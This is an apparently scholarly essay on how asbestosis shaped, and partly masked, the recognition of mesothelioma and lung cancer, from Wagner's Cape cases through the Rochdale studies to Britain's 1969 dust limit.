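### The Cape discovery, 1956 to 1960

In 1954 South Africa's Government Mining Engineer asked the Pneumoconiosis Research Unit in Johannesburg, which studied lung diseases caused by dust, to investigate the country's asbestos fields and find out whether South African asbestos caused the diseases doctors had already identified in Western countries. Christopher Wagner, a young pathologist, became the unit's asbestos research fellow the same year, according to *Pioneers in African Occupational Health* (2020).

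In February 1956 Wagner autopsied a 36-year-old black labourer who had spent thirteen years at the gold mines. The man's doctors had suspected tuberculosis, but Wagner found "a huge gelatinous tumour" filling the right side of the chest. It was a mesothelioma, and both lungs showed asbestosis. The man came from Kuruman, in the crocidolite-mining country of the northern Cape, but no one knew whether he had worked in the mines there.

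Christopher Sleggs, who ran a tuberculosis hospital in Kimberley, had meanwhile noticed that some patients with fluid around the lung did not improve on tuberculosis drugs. According to Doll, he also noticed that these patients all came from the same direction. Early in 1956 Sleggs treated six patients with gross thickening of the pleura, and biopsies showed mesothelioma in two. Over the next two years the doctors found eight more cases in the region and five elsewhere in the country, bringing the total to sixteen with Wagner's first case. Paul Marchand, a chest surgeon in Johannesburg, took many of the biopsies.

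Wagner and colleagues gave two reasons for suspecting asbestos at this stage. The first patient's lungs contained asbestos, and ten of the patients came from a hospital where doctors in a large asbestos-mining area sent suspected cases of tuberculosis.

The patients' histories did not support the idea that asbestos was the cause. They included housewives, domestic servants, cattle herders, farmers, a water bailiff, an insurance agent and an accountant, and none of them was working at an asbestos mine. Doll remarks that the explanation "seemed very unlikely at first". The doctors went back to the patients and their families and asked where the patients had lived and what work they had done since childhood. They also re-examined old biopsy specimens.

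The accountant had lived in Kuruman until he was seven. From 1926 to 1931 a crushing mill operated there within 300 yards of the main street, and he had played on the waste dumps. His only later contact with asbestos was auditing the books of a mine. A social worker had left the area at five, though she later worked as a clerk in an asbestos warehouse. The housewife with supposed tuberculous pleurisy had grown up among the mines and moved away twenty years before. Her father, a farmer, had already died of the same tumour. His exposure included many years of underground mining. His doctors diagnosed the tumour in January 1957 but did not obtain the details of his exposure until July 1959.

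When Wagner and colleagues submitted their paper in April 1960, they had 33 cases, 22 in men and 11 in women. Of these, 28 had some association with the Cape asbestos field and four had worked with asbestos in industry. The relatives of the remaining patient denied any exposure. An addendum brought the total to 47 by the end of June, with a possible link to crocidolite in 45. The case histories and analysis in the paper cover only the original 33.

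The series had no formal control group, which was a serious gap. Many people in the mining districts had breathed asbestos, so a Kimberley hospital would have found a history of exposure among its patients with almost any disease. Two other observations made up for much of this. Pathologists in Johannesburg had examined 10,000 lungs over five years and found no such tumour outside this series. And the four industrial patients had apparently never been in the mining district. Two had lagged locomotive boilers, one had lagged steam pipes, and one had made fireproof clothing during the war. If something else in the northern Cape had caused the tumours, it would not explain why these four had them.

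Wagner and his colleagues nevertheless described the pathological evidence as "not conclusive". They had found asbestos in only eight of the 33 patients, mainly because most biopsies contained no lung tissue. They also reported evidence against the link, having found no mesothelioma when they examined the lungs of 20 asbestos miners from the Cape field and 24 people with asbestosis from the Lydenburg district of the Transvaal. They suggested that too little time might have passed since exposure, or that individuals differed in susceptibility. The Transvaal men had all died while still employed, most after fairly short service. Riva and colleagues cite the historian Jock McCulloch, who adds that the Transvaal communities were poor and isolated and had no chest specialist like Sleggs. When physicians searched there in the 1980s, they found many cases of the disease.

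A doctor who looked for new asbestos diseases among miners with asbestosis, the obvious place to look, would have examined 44 sets of lungs and found none. The tumours appeared in patients at a tuberculosis hospital that took in people from the whole district, including many who had never been miners and some who had moved away.

### How asbestosis helped

The discovery counts against a strong version of the masking claim, because earlier work on dust diseases helped Wagner make it. He had a post doing research commissioned by a government worried about those diseases. He recognised asbestos bodies because pathologists had learned to look for them in asbestosis. If his first patient, a gold-mine labourer with a rare tumour, had not also had asbestosis, Wagner would have had much less reason to think of asbestos. Asbestos bodies had also led Owen's colleagues in Bournemouth to take a job history.

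Doctors had long mistaken the tumour for tuberculosis, and effective tuberculosis drugs eventually helped expose the error. Before these drugs, a death from supposed tuberculous pleurisy needed no special explanation. Once most patients recovered with treatment, those who did not stood out, and Sleggs saw them because he ran the hospital they all came to.

If the investigators had required asbestosis in every case, they would still have excluded many people with mesothelioma. Researchers found over the next few years that the tumour followed exposure to asbestos with or without asbestosis. Wagner soon described a patient whose only known exposure was three months of lagging boilers. In *Asbestos carcinogenesis* (1975), he contrasted mesothelioma with lung cancer, which on the evidence accepted at the time occurred in people with definite asbestosis.

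### The London patients and their neighbours

Newhouse and Thompson made the comparison that the South African work had lacked. They began with Hourihane's 83 confirmed cases, 56 of the pleura and 27 of the peritoneum, and traced the histories of 76. Thompson interviewed the relatives of 68 patients at home, mostly in the East End, for at least an hour each. Medical records were little help because the health service received a patient's notes after the death and destroyed them within three years.

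For comparison, they chose 76 patients with other diseases, matched by sex and five-year period of birth. Most came from the same hospital's wards, and a few from a neighbouring geriatric hospital. Each person appears once in the table, and the last two columns apply only to the mesothelioma patients.

| Contact with asbestos | Mesothelioma patients | Comparison patients | Mean age at first exposure | Mean years from first exposure to death |
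|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | 23 | 2 | 22.5 | 29.4 |
| Lagging and insulation | 8 | 4 | 15.6 | 38.4 |
| Shared a home with an asbestos worker | 9 | 1 | 17.9 | 37.9 |
| Handled asbestos cargo at the docks | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| Lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory, no other contact | 11 | 5 | 8.5 | 48.6 |
| None found | 25 | 62 | – | – |
| Total | 76 | 76 | | |

Forty of the mesothelioma patients had a history of exposure other than living near a factory, against nine of the others. Their odds of exposure were about eight times as high, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Among people without such exposure, 11 of 36 mesothelioma patients had lived near a factory, against 5 of 67 of the others, a smaller but still significant difference.

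The interviewers knew which patients had mesothelioma and might have pressed their relatives harder. Newhouse and Thompson acknowledged this, but noted that the comparison patients could answer for themselves, while the mesothelioma histories mostly came from relatives who might not know. One widow had no idea that her husband had worked at an asbestos factory for two months in 1941, before they married, until the factory's files showed it. A stronger check came from seventeen other patients whose original diagnosis of mesothelioma was later rejected by Hourihane. None of them had any known exposure to asbestos.

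The people exposed at home were mostly women who had washed or brushed a husband's work clothes. Two were men who, as boys, had sisters working in an asbestos factory. One of the sisters was a spinner from 1925 to 1936 and died of asbestosis in 1946. A newspaper report of her inquest mentioned that she used to come home with dust on her clothes. Her brother, who had no other known contact with asbestos, died of mesothelioma in 1956. Ten years before his death, the inquest had recorded how the dust reached him, as a detail of her asbestosis.

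The groups died at similar average ages, between 50 and 57, but the neighbours had been exposed from early childhood. Their longer times in the last column therefore don't show that lighter exposure takes longer to cause the tumour.

Newhouse and Thompson also compared the patients' jobs with the 1931 regulations, and counted only ten of the 31 who had worked with asbestos in jobs that the rules covered. This count is probably a little low. All ten came from the one factory with detailed records, and two makers of moulded pipe insulation were classed as outside the rules, although the regulations listed insulation sections. The appendix also includes an asbestos mixer at another factory. Adding these three gives thirteen, but the rules still did not cover the other eighteen workers or the twenty relatives and neighbours.

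This is the best evidence so far that the rules missed the people at risk of mesothelioma, but it does not show that the focus on asbestosis was the reason. Factory law protected people at work, so the 1931 code would have left out the neighbours whichever disease it was meant to prevent. That explanation does not apply to the laggers, who were exposed at work. All eight had done the work for more than twenty years, and three had worked on ship repairs in dockyards, which Wilson had refused to regulate on practical grounds.

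In the United States, Irving Selikoff was studying the same trade. Craighead credits him with recognising mesothelioma among workers at a New Jersey factory that made amosite insulation for ships, where the first cases were in the peritoneum. Selikoff also studied insulation workers through their union, and presented his findings at a conference of the New York Academy of Sciences in October 1964. *Mortality Experiences of Asbestos Insulation Workers 1943-1968* later covered union branches in New York and New Jersey. Union records were useful because insulators moved between building sites and shipyards too often for any one employer's doctor to follow them for long, but many stayed in the same union for life.

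## How evidence of lung cancer was read as a problem of the past

Doctors began to report lung cancer in asbestos workers twenty-five years before Wagner and his colleagues described the mesotheliomas of the Cape. These reports were the first sign that asbestos did more than scar the lungs. But many who accepted the evidence saw the cancer as a complication of asbestosis or a result of past work in dusty factories. Both views implied that the 1931 regulations were already dealing with the problem.

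### The first cases

In January 1934 an emaciated man of 57 came to a hospital dispensary in South Carolina, short of breath and with pain in his right side. He had worked as a weaver since he was about sixteen, first in cotton mills and then, for about 21 years, in an asbestos factory. His doctors diagnosed asbestosis and chronic pneumonia, and he died that March. At the autopsy the base of his right lung looked like tuberculosis to the naked eye, but the microscope showed a cancer that had started in the lining of an airway.

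Lynch and Smith (1935), in *Pulmonary Asbestosis III*, described lung cancer in a man with asbestosis. They knew of no earlier case in an asbestos miner or mill worker, though pathologists had examined few people with asbestosis by then. They were sure that the scarring had come before the tumour. They suggested that chronic irritation of the airways might have caused the cancer, which fitted the usual theory of such cancers at the time. They described the man's 43 years of dusty work closely but did not mention whether he smoked.

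They also discussed miners in the Erz Mountains, on the border of Saxony and Bohemia, who had suffered for centuries from a lung disease that doctors by then recognised as cancer. One group of pathologists had found severe dust deposits in the miners' lungs and blamed those. Another had found only moderate deposits and thought the kind of dust mattered more, while several investigators suspected arsenic or the radioactive gas now called radon. Asbestos raised much the same question of whether the lung scarring or the substance itself caused the cancer.

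Other reports followed. The pathologist S. R. Gloyne described two cases in 1935, and Wilhelm Hueper gave the subject more than seven pages in his 1942 textbook on occupational tumours. According to Gee and Greenberg, a freelance investigator called Tage had already told Britain's Trades Union Congress in 1932 about three people from the Cape Asbestos Company in Barking who had both asbestosis and cancer. Legge, by then its medical adviser, wrote that the Congress could be "quit of" Tage by paying him a small fee.

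The German authorities accepted by 1938 that asbestos caused lung cancer, and made the cancer a compensable disease in 1943. Extra cases among asbestos workers were easier for them to notice than for later investigators, because smoking had not yet made lung cancer common.

### The British autopsy figures

In his report for 1947, published in 1949, Merewether, by then Chief Inspector of Factories, reviewed 235 deaths over 22 years. In each case, doctors had blamed asbestosis or an autopsy had confirmed it. Ozonoff recounts that 31 of these people, or 13.2 per cent, also had cancer of the lung or pleura. Among people who died with silicosis, the proportion was 1.32 per cent, about the same as in the general population. At that rate, about three of the 235 would have had cancer.

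Merewether counted cancers of the lung and pleura in a single category. Many pathologists still believed that cancer of the pleura always spread from a tumour elsewhere in the body, so they had little reason to count it separately. Some of the 31 deaths in that category may have been from mesothelioma. If so, British officials had already recorded mesothelioma deaths but had counted them with lung cancers.

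The figures could also be biased, because they were shares of a list of deaths and some deaths may have been more likely to be listed than others. A worker with an unexplained chest tumour may have been more likely to have an autopsy than one who died of a heart attack, and so more likely to have his asbestosis discovered. Selikoff (1964) noted that some investigators therefore thought the evidence suggested, but did not prove, that asbestos workers had more lung cancer than other people. The Industrial Hygiene Foundation, which studied miners in Quebec with the asbestos companies' help, was also sceptical of the autopsy series. Its investigators particularly thanked Paul Cartier, the doctor who had mentioned two mesotheliomas at a Canadian mine in 1952.

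### Cancer as a complication of asbestosis

"Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung", a 1949 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* probably written by Hueper, discussed Merewether's figures and concluded that the cancer was a result of asbestosis. Ozonoff, writing more than sixty years later, still describes the discovery as showing that asbestosis caused lung cancer.

Whether asbestosis or asbestos itself causes lung cancer matters for prevention. A factory might reduce its dust until nobody develops asbestosis. If asbestos-related lung cancer can arise only in scarred tissue, it will disappear too. If the fibres can cause cancer without scarring, some of the risk will remain, and a doctor who looks only for asbestosis will miss it.

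The idea that scarring came first was plausible. Lynch and Smith's patient had extensive scarring, and the tumour had grown from an airway whose lining had already changed. Scarring and lung cancer were also both most common in people with long, heavy exposure, but this pattern fits equally well with the dust causing each disease separately.

Merewether's comparison with silicosis counted against the view that scarring alone was enough to cause lung cancer. Silicosis also scars the lungs badly, yet people who died with it had no more lung cancer than anyone else. A defender of that view could fairly reply that the scars differ, since silicosis typically forms nodules and asbestosis spreads more diffusely, but this concedes that something particular to asbestos matters.

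The autopsy series could not settle the question because Merewether had included only people who had asbestosis. He could find out how many of them had cancer, but not how many asbestos workers had cancer without asbestosis.

Later evidence had a similar weakness. In the 1980s, doctors examined lung tissue from 138 insulation workers with lung cancer and found scarring in every case, although X-rays showed it in only 113 (82 per cent). This does not strongly support the complication theory, because scarring was common in the trade. Gee and Greenberg report that Selikoff had found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulators with at least twenty years' exposure (86 per cent). The two groups are not strictly comparable, and the doctors may have read the X-rays differently. But if most insulators had scarred lungs, most of those who developed cancer would have them too, even if the scarring did not cause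 the cancer.

Asbestosis was a poor guide to how many people lung cancer would kill. *Cancer Risk of Asbestos Exposure* reproduces Selikoff's figures for 632 insulators in New York and New Jersey, which count deaths from twenty years after each man's first exposure. Between 1943 and 1962, asbestosis killed 12 of them and lung cancer killed 42, compared with an expected 6. Doll had described lung cancer as a hazard for heavily exposed workers. Selikoff believed the insulators' exposure had been light and intermittent, although the amount of asbestosis among them suggests it was heavier than he thought.

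The complication theory lasted longest in compensation law. Britain did not compensate workers for asbestos-related lung cancer until about thirty years after Doll's 1955 study, and then only if they also had asbestosis. This requirement was practical because asbestosis was good evidence that a claimant had breathed a lot of dust. But it also kept cancers without asbestosis out of the compensation records, so nobody could use those records to test whether asbestos caused lung cancer only in people with asbestosis.

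### How better dust control could reveal more cancer

Lung cancer was hard to see in the early factories partly because asbestosis killed workers first, another case of competing mortality. Ozonoff writes that as exposures fell, workers lived longer, which "unmasked" lung cancer, a disease with a longer latency.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores all other causes of death. A thousand people start work in a very dusty factory and another thousand in a factory with half as much dust.

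| Illustrative example | Very dusty factory | Half as much dust |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Die of asbestosis within 20 years | 600 | 100 |
| Live long enough to develop lung cancer | 400 | 900 |
| Share of these who die of lung cancer caused by asbestos | 20% | 10% |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 80 | 90 |
| Lung cancer as a share of all asbestos deaths | 12% | 47% |

Halving the dust saves 490 lives and halves each survivor's risk of lung cancer. Yet lung cancer deaths rise from 80 to 90, because more than twice as many people live long enough to be at risk. If the survivors' risk had instead fallen to 5 per cent, lung cancer deaths would have dropped to 45, but they would still have made up a much larger share of all deaths than before.

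The British records show a change of this kind. Selikoff cites a later Factory Department count of 365 deaths with asbestosis between 1924 and 1955, of which 65 involved cancer of the lung or pleura. If that count includes Merewether's 235 deaths, 34 of the remaining 130 involved these cancers, or 26 per cent, twice the earlier proportion. Competing mortality probably explains part of the increase, but lung cancer was also becoming more common among British smokers, and doctors who had read Merewether's report had reason to look for it.

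Asbestosis masked lung cancer regardless of what anyone believed, because workers who died of asbestosis at thirty had usually not lived long enough to develop lung cancer. Even open-minded doctors with unlimited research money would have found few cases among them.

### The Rochdale studies

To avoid the problems of the autopsy lists, an investigator had to start with a list of workers, find out what happened to each of them, and compare their deaths with the number expected at normal death rates. In 1953 Turner Brothers asked Doll to do this at its Rochdale factory. The company's own investigations had found no excess of lung cancer in the district, but its doctor, John Knox, admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil".

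In 1955, Doll published his finding that men exposed for twenty years or more had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to stop him from publishing. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, reports that Doll's revisions to his drafts suggested that the dust regulations had eliminated the hazard, and that company pressure may explain the revisions.

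With or without such pressure, the dates made this conclusion tempting. Almost everyone with twenty years' exposure by 1953 had started before the regulations took effect. The excess cancers did come from the old conditions, but cancers from the newer conditions could hardly have appeared yet.

Knox, Doll and their colleagues updated the study in 1964. That October, Turner Brothers' staff used the results at the New York conference where Selikoff and Newhouse presented theirs, and the paper appeared in 1965. Knox, Doll and their colleagues wrote that it was possible that "the specific occupational hazards to life have been completely eliminated". In the same sentence, they warned that nobody could yet assert this with confidence and that more observations were needed. Gee and Greenberg quote only the reassuring words. Tweedale quotes the full sentence and remarks that the first half appealed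 most to the company.

### How little a clean result could prove

Only workers hired after the regulations took effect could show whether the new conditions were safe. The Rochdale investigators counted these workers from 1933. Someone hired that year could have 20 years' experience by 1953 and 28 by 1961. Tweedale says only 198 men had 20 or more years' experience in the factory by 1961.

A rough calculation shows how much such a small group could reveal. Some of the 198 may have started before 1933, but suppose, generously, that none did. They would have reached the twentieth year after starting between 1953 and 1961, so investigators could have watched each man for an average of about four years after that, or about 800 years of observation in total. Suppose also, for illustration, that one in a thousand men their age normally died of lung cancer each year. The investigators would then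 expect 0.8 lung cancer deaths even if the factory were safe.

| True risk of lung cancer | Deaths expected among the 198 men | Chance of seeing no more than one death |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | 81% |
| Twice normal | 1.6 | 52% |
| Ten times normal | 8 | 0.3% |

On these assumptions, one death or none would have been excellent evidence that the old tenfold risk had gone. It would have been weak evidence against a doubled risk, which would add less than one death on average and give the same result about half the time.

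The study could show even less about mesothelioma. The disease has an average latency of forty years, so a typical case in someone hired in 1933 would appear in 1973, and a claim in 1965 about all "hazards to life" went well beyond the evidence. Hilton Lewinsohn, another Turner Brothers doctor, visited Selikoff in 1971 and told him of several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that the published studies had not included. Selikoff insisted that investigators should follow the men for at least thirty years, but Lewinsohn expected that Selikoff would eventually turn out to be wrong.

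Longer observation supported Selikoff. *A mortality study among workers in an English asbestos factory* (1977) reports a further eight and a half years of follow-up. Among 963 people first exposed in 1933 or later, 31 had died of lung cancer, against 19.3 expected. An excess this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. Another 35 had died of non-malignant respiratory disease, against 25 expected, and five had died of pleural mesothelioma. In total, about 27 more workers had died of these diseases than expected, or one in every 36, and many of the group were still alive.

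The same study found much more disease among people first exposed before 1933. Knox and Doll had therefore been right to conclude from their 1965 data that conditions had improved a great deal. They were wrong to think that the hazard might also be gone, which those data could not support.

Gee and Greenberg call this gap the *latency lacuna*. The effects of today's exposure will not appear for decades, and by then dust levels will have changed, so people can again say that the deaths reflect conditions that no longer exist. Nobody could have learned much about lung cancer under Britain's 1969 rules before 1989, or about a typical mesothelioma before 2009, ten years after Britain banned asbestos.

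The gap explains why people lacked evidence about current conditions, but they still had to decide what to assume. If they believed that cancer followed scarring, and that scarring required a minimum dose, then the decline of asbestosis gave them reason to worry less about cancer too.

Doll's later explanation of his views is consistent with this but does not confirm it. When Tweedale asked him in 1998 whether the warnings had been too weak, he replied that in the 1950s and 1960s no one had thought the cancer risk was "likely to be proportional to dose down to trivial levels". He did not mention asbestosis, and someone could have believed in a safe dose for other reasons. He may also have remembered the period as simpler than it was. Tweedale notes that official inquiries Doll chaired in 1968 and 1971 had concluded that "no amount of exposure is completely free from risk", although the government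 did not release their reports until 1975.

### Who was left out of the studies

The Rochdale results came from the regulated parts of a single factory, where dust control was among the best. At the New York conference, British government figures showed lung cancer increasing among asbestos workers generally, with many of the cases coming from insulation and other work outside the factories. Julian Peto, a statistician who joined Doll's research in 1974, later called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake".

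Tweedale attributes it partly to the 1931 regulations, which had encouraged people to think of asbestos dust as a danger only in certain factory processes. This suggests another way asbestosis could have masked cancer. Officials had used asbestosis to choose many of the processes they regulated, and epidemiologists then studied the people who worked in them. Those studies gave a misleadingly favourable picture of the whole industry.

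Another possible explanation is that factory workers were easier to trace than insulators, because they appeared on a payroll. This may be why Doll did not begin with insulators in 1953. It is a less convincing reason for continuing to rely on Rochdale in the 1970s, since Selikoff had traced insulators through their union and his results were public by 1964.

### "Conditions have improved," 1906 to 1985

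The belief that the worst was over predates the regulations. When Montague Murray described his Charing Cross patient to the 1906 committee, he added that "considerable trouble is now taken to prevent the inhalation of the dust", so the disease was less likely than before. Gee and Greenberg accuse him of treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, which is a little unfair, since he was passing on what he had heard and claimed only that the risk had fallen. But no one tested that claim, and Gee and Greenberg think it may have influenced the committee's decision to leave asbestos off its list.

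Bartrip quotes a similar remark from 1928 by John Bridge, a senior medical inspector, who wrote that earlier instructions to install ventilation "must have checked the earlier incidence" of the disease. Within two years Merewether had found asbestosis in a quarter of the workers he examined. The Home Secretary made a similar argument to Bridge's in 1934.

Each of these men was probably right that factories had become less dusty. Murray and Bridge were talking only about asbestosis, since nobody had yet reported a link with cancer. The Rochdale investigators applied the same argument to cancer. It was weaker there because they needed to wait longer to see the effect of lower dust levels and did not know how much dust was safe.

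By the 1970s the argument depended on how dusty the past had been. A 1968 paper on Rochdale gave dust levels that never exceeded 8 f/ml. In 1977, when Peto was comparing the deaths with past exposure, Turner Brothers maintained that the average in some jobs had been as high as 26 f/ml even in 1972. Peto thought averages after 1931 had never exceeded 15 f/ml. Tweedale points out that high figures now suited the company, because they allowed it to blame the deaths on old conditions and made the current limit of 2 f/ml look safe by comparison.

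In 1985 Doll believed that mesothelioma would soon be under control, as he had believed of lung cancer thirty years earlier. But mesothelioma deaths were still rising, and Britain's use of asbestos had peaked only in the previous decade. In 1995 Peto and his colleagues published much higher projections, and found that a quarter of the people whose deaths they studied had done building and maintenance work.

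### The pensioners' party

Healthy old workers gave people another reason to think asbestos was safe. When Knox visited the Canadian mines at Thetford in 1952, he reported to Turner Brothers that he had been assured many workers over seventy were still employed and were "active and vigorous". David Gee heard the same argument in the 1980s, when he toured British asbestos plants as a union safety adviser. Workers, who had no obvious reason to conceal the danger, told him about colleagues who had spent twenty or thirty years in the factory and still came to the annual party for pensioners. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the workers were generalising from the people they could see, and those who had died or were too ill could not attend.

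Lucy Deane had identified the problem in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade had some old workers, "the survivors of their mates", who seemed to thrive in it. Murray's patient was briefly one of them. Deane thought that only comparative mortality statistics could prove less obvious injuries, but that inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to collect them. The European Environment Agency's editors argue that the methods for monitoring a workforce were well within the capabilities of the day. Both may be right, since an inspector who visited a factory occasionally could hardly trace everyone who had left it, but a government department or a large company could have tried.

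Selikoff's insulators show how little anyone could learn by looking at the survivors. Of the 632 men, 253 died between 1943 and 1962 after passing their twentieth year in the trade, against 196 expected. About 370 were still alive at the end of that period, when normal death rates would have left about 430, so an observer would have had to notice that roughly one man in every seven or eight was missing. The survivors may also have looked unusually fit. The insulators had fewer deaths than expected from causes other than cancer and asbestosis (146 against 165), perhaps because only fairly healthy men could do such heavy work for twenty years.

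## Dust limits calculated from asbestosis alone

Britain had no numerical limit of its own for asbestos dust until 1969. Before that, factory inspectors published the American guideline of 177 particles per millilitre as general advice, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1982). The new limit was 2 fibres per millilitre (f/ml) for chrysotile and amosite. It was calculated from the sounds that doctors had heard in the lungs of 290 men still working at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale. The calculation did not use deaths or tumours, although Doll had found the excess of lung cancer at the same factory.

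### The 1968 calculation

The British Occupational Hygiene Society, a professional body for people who measure and control hazards at work, published its standard for chrysotile in 1968. G. Berry, who sat on the subcommittee responsible for it, explained the reasoning at a 1972 conference in Lyon (proceedings edited by Bogovski, Gilson and colleagues, 1973).

Berry did not believe that a limit could guarantee complete safety. Even if none of 1,000 people exposed to a certain dose has a disease, the true risk could be nearly 3 in 1,000. The American guideline was based on 108 workers without clear asbestosis, so by the same arithmetic the risk could be nearly 3 per cent. Berry therefore avoided the usual term, "threshold limit value", and wrote of a "hygiene standard". If asbestos was assumed to be essential, with no effective substitute, someone had to decide how much disease to accept.

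The subcommittee chose *basal rales* as its sign of disease, which are crackling sounds at the base of the lungs that a doctor hears through a stethoscope as the patient breathes in. All the men had worked at the factory for at least ten years by 1966. The investigators grouped them by kind of job and length of service, then multiplied each group's estimated average dust level by the years worked to get a dose in fibre-years. The table combines these groups into three bands.

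| Average dose of the group | Men | Men with basal rales | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 107 fibre-years | 72 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 131 to 202 fibre-years | 137 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 296 fibre-years or more | 81 | 13 | 16% |

The subcommittee assumed that each man had his own dose at which rales would first appear, and that the logarithms of these doses followed a bell curve. It fitted the curve to the data and estimated that 1 per cent of men would have rales at a dose of 112 fibre-years. Spread over a working life of fifty years, that dose comes to 2.24 f/ml, and the society set the limit at 2 f/ml.

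Thirteen of the sixteen cases were in the most heavily exposed men, so the shape of the curve depended mainly on them. Near the proposed limit, there were only 72 men and one case. If the true risk for those 72 had been 3 per cent, there would still have been no more than one case about a third of the time. The society had used its best estimate, with no margin for error. Berry acknowledged that to be 95 per cent sure of keeping the risk down to 1 per cent, the dose could not exceed 51 fibre-years, or about 1 f/ml over fifty years.

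Like Merewether's survey, the sample included only men who were still employed, so it probably understated the risk. Berry acknowledged the possible bias.

The dust estimates were also doubtful. They put the average in the dustier jobs at 11 to 15 f/ml, but another 1968 paper on Rochdale gave levels that never exceeded 8 f/ml. If the true averages were a third lower than the subcommittee supposed, the men had developed rales after breathing a third less dust, and the limit should have been about 1.5 f/ml.

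Berry argued that a committee could accept a higher rate of a mild, early sign of disease only if regular examinations found the affected workers, it was practical to move them out of the dust, and moving them stopped the disease from getting worse. Regan counted rales among the best indicators of asbestosis, along with abnormal X-rays and clubbed fingertips, but the last condition was doubtful because asbestosis often progresses after exposure ends. The conditions could not be met for mesothelioma, which had no early sign that would let a doctor move a worker in time.

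Other data could produce a quite different limit for the same disease. At the Lyon conference, J. C. McDonald applied the 1 per cent rule to X-ray changes in chrysotile miners and millers, mostly in Quebec. He got a limit of 2 million particles per cubic foot, perhaps 5 f/ml, though he doubted that anyone could convert particles to fibres reliably. He also described the British criterion as a 1 per cent risk of "clinically significant disease", whereas the subcommittee had intended an early sign in 1 per cent of workers.

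### A known cancer outside the calculation

Gee and Greenberg write that most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma. The government still adopted the society's figure in its guidance on the 1969 regulations, and applied it to amosite as well as chrysotile.

Gee and Greenberg say that the 1969 limit took no account of lung cancer or mesothelioma. This is fair for the 2 f/ml limit, but the guidance set a separate limit of 0.2 f/ml for crocidolite. The most likely reason for making it ten times stricter is that doctors by then associated mesothelioma particularly with crocidolite. Officials could evidently allow for a cancer without having its dose-response curve, but they did so for only one type of asbestos.

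In brief remarks on cancer, Berry wrote that some evidence indicated the extra lung cancers occurred mainly in people with asbestosis, but that the position on mesothelioma was "uncertain". If so, a limit that prevented asbestosis would also prevent most of the extra lung cancers. Nobody could assume this of mesothelioma, which investigators had already found in people without asbestosis.

Mesothelioma was probably unconceived when it was omitted in 1931, but by 1969 the disease was known and the problem was uncertainty about the risk at a given dose. A calculation that uses only diseases with a known dose-response curve gives all others a weight of zero, so the result was the same as if nobody had heard of mesothelioma. But officials who know of a harm can add a safety margin or restrict the material, which they cannot do for a harm they have not thought of.

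Asbestosis contributed to the omission because doctors could relate it to measured dust, which made it possible to calculate a limit. Without such a disease, the society would have had no basis for a figure of 2 f/ml, and the government would have had to choose openly between guessing a limit and banning asbestos. Critics at Lyon objected that the standard rested on very little data and on asbestosis, which they considered minor compared with cancer. Its defenders replied that the 1968 report had acknowledged the scanty data and recommended continual review. Both sides were right, but factories had to comply only with the limit itself.

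The government soon stopped treating 2 f/ml as harmless, and from 1976 it also told employers to reduce exposure to the minimum that was reasonably practicable. When an MP asked what levels of white asbestos dust were acceptable (Hansard, 1979), the minister gave this duty first and then the limit of 2 f/ml, averaged over four hours. Averaging over only four hours made the limit somewhat stricter than the society's calculation required, because dust levels fluctuate and a factory that never exceeded 2 f/ml in any four-hour period would have had a lower average over the years.

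American officials were more explicit about what their limit would not prevent. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a government research body, also recommended 2 f/ml in 1972. Its *Revised Recommended Asbestos Standard* (1976) says the institute had believed that this level would "prevent" asbestosis but had openly recognised that it would not prevent cancer. The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), first cut the American limit from 12 f/ml to 5 by emergency regulation, kept it at 5 in its standard of June 1972, and lowered it to 2 in July 1976.

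### Peto's estimate of one in ten

In 1978 Julian Peto re-examined the British limit and gave evidence to the Simpson committee, a government inquiry into asbestos. In his published estimate, about 10 per cent of male asbestos workers might eventually die of some asbestos disease, cancers included, after fifty years at 2 f/ml, though Gee and Greenberg report his conclusion as asbestosis in one worker in ten. The 1968 standard had aimed to keep an early sign of a single disease, asbestosis, to 1 per cent.

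Peto had no accurate data for levels below 2 f/ml and did not expect any in the foreseeable future, so he assumed that extra deaths from each disease were proportional to the dust level. On this assumption, cutting the dust to a fifth cuts the extra deaths to a fifth, but some extra deaths remain at any level above zero. He warned that his numbers were small and came from one factory, and that nearly all the extra deaths were among men first exposed more than twenty years earlier, when dust measurements were poor.

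He also thought it might be reasonable to suppose there was a safe threshold for deaths from asbestosis. His one-in-ten figure is therefore weak evidence that the limit failed to protect against asbestosis, but much better evidence that it was wrong for cancer.

The limit probably also failed to keep the risk of asbestosis to the target of 1 per cent. Peto believed that the original analysis might have underestimated illness as well as death at low doses. The missing workers and the doubtful dust levels would both have made the limit too lenient. Even if no workers had been missing and the dust levels had been accurate, the data could not have excluded a risk of several per cent.

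More recent evidence suggests that scarring can follow much smaller doses. *The asbestos–asbestosis exposure–response relationship* (2024) covers Danish workers followed from 1979 to 2015, none of whom had an estimated dose above 18 fibre-years. The rate of asbestosis rose by about 18 per cent with each additional fibre-year, and was nearly twice as high in the most exposed third as in the least exposed. Doses were estimated from people's jobs, and diagnoses came from a hospital register. Doctors who know that a patient worked with asbestos may be more likely to diagnose lung scarring as asbestosis. The relative rates also cannot show how many workers at 2 f/ml would become ill, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that asbestosis becomes a concern only at about 100 fibre-years.

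### From 2 f/ml to the bans

The Simpson committee began work in 1976, after a critical report on how inspectors had enforced the 1931 regulations at Acre Mill, a Cape company factory in Yorkshire. In 1979 it recommended limits of 1 f/ml for chrysotile and 0.5 f/ml for amosite. It also proposed banning crocidolite and insulation spraying, which industry had already largely abandoned, and licensing the contractors who removed old asbestos.

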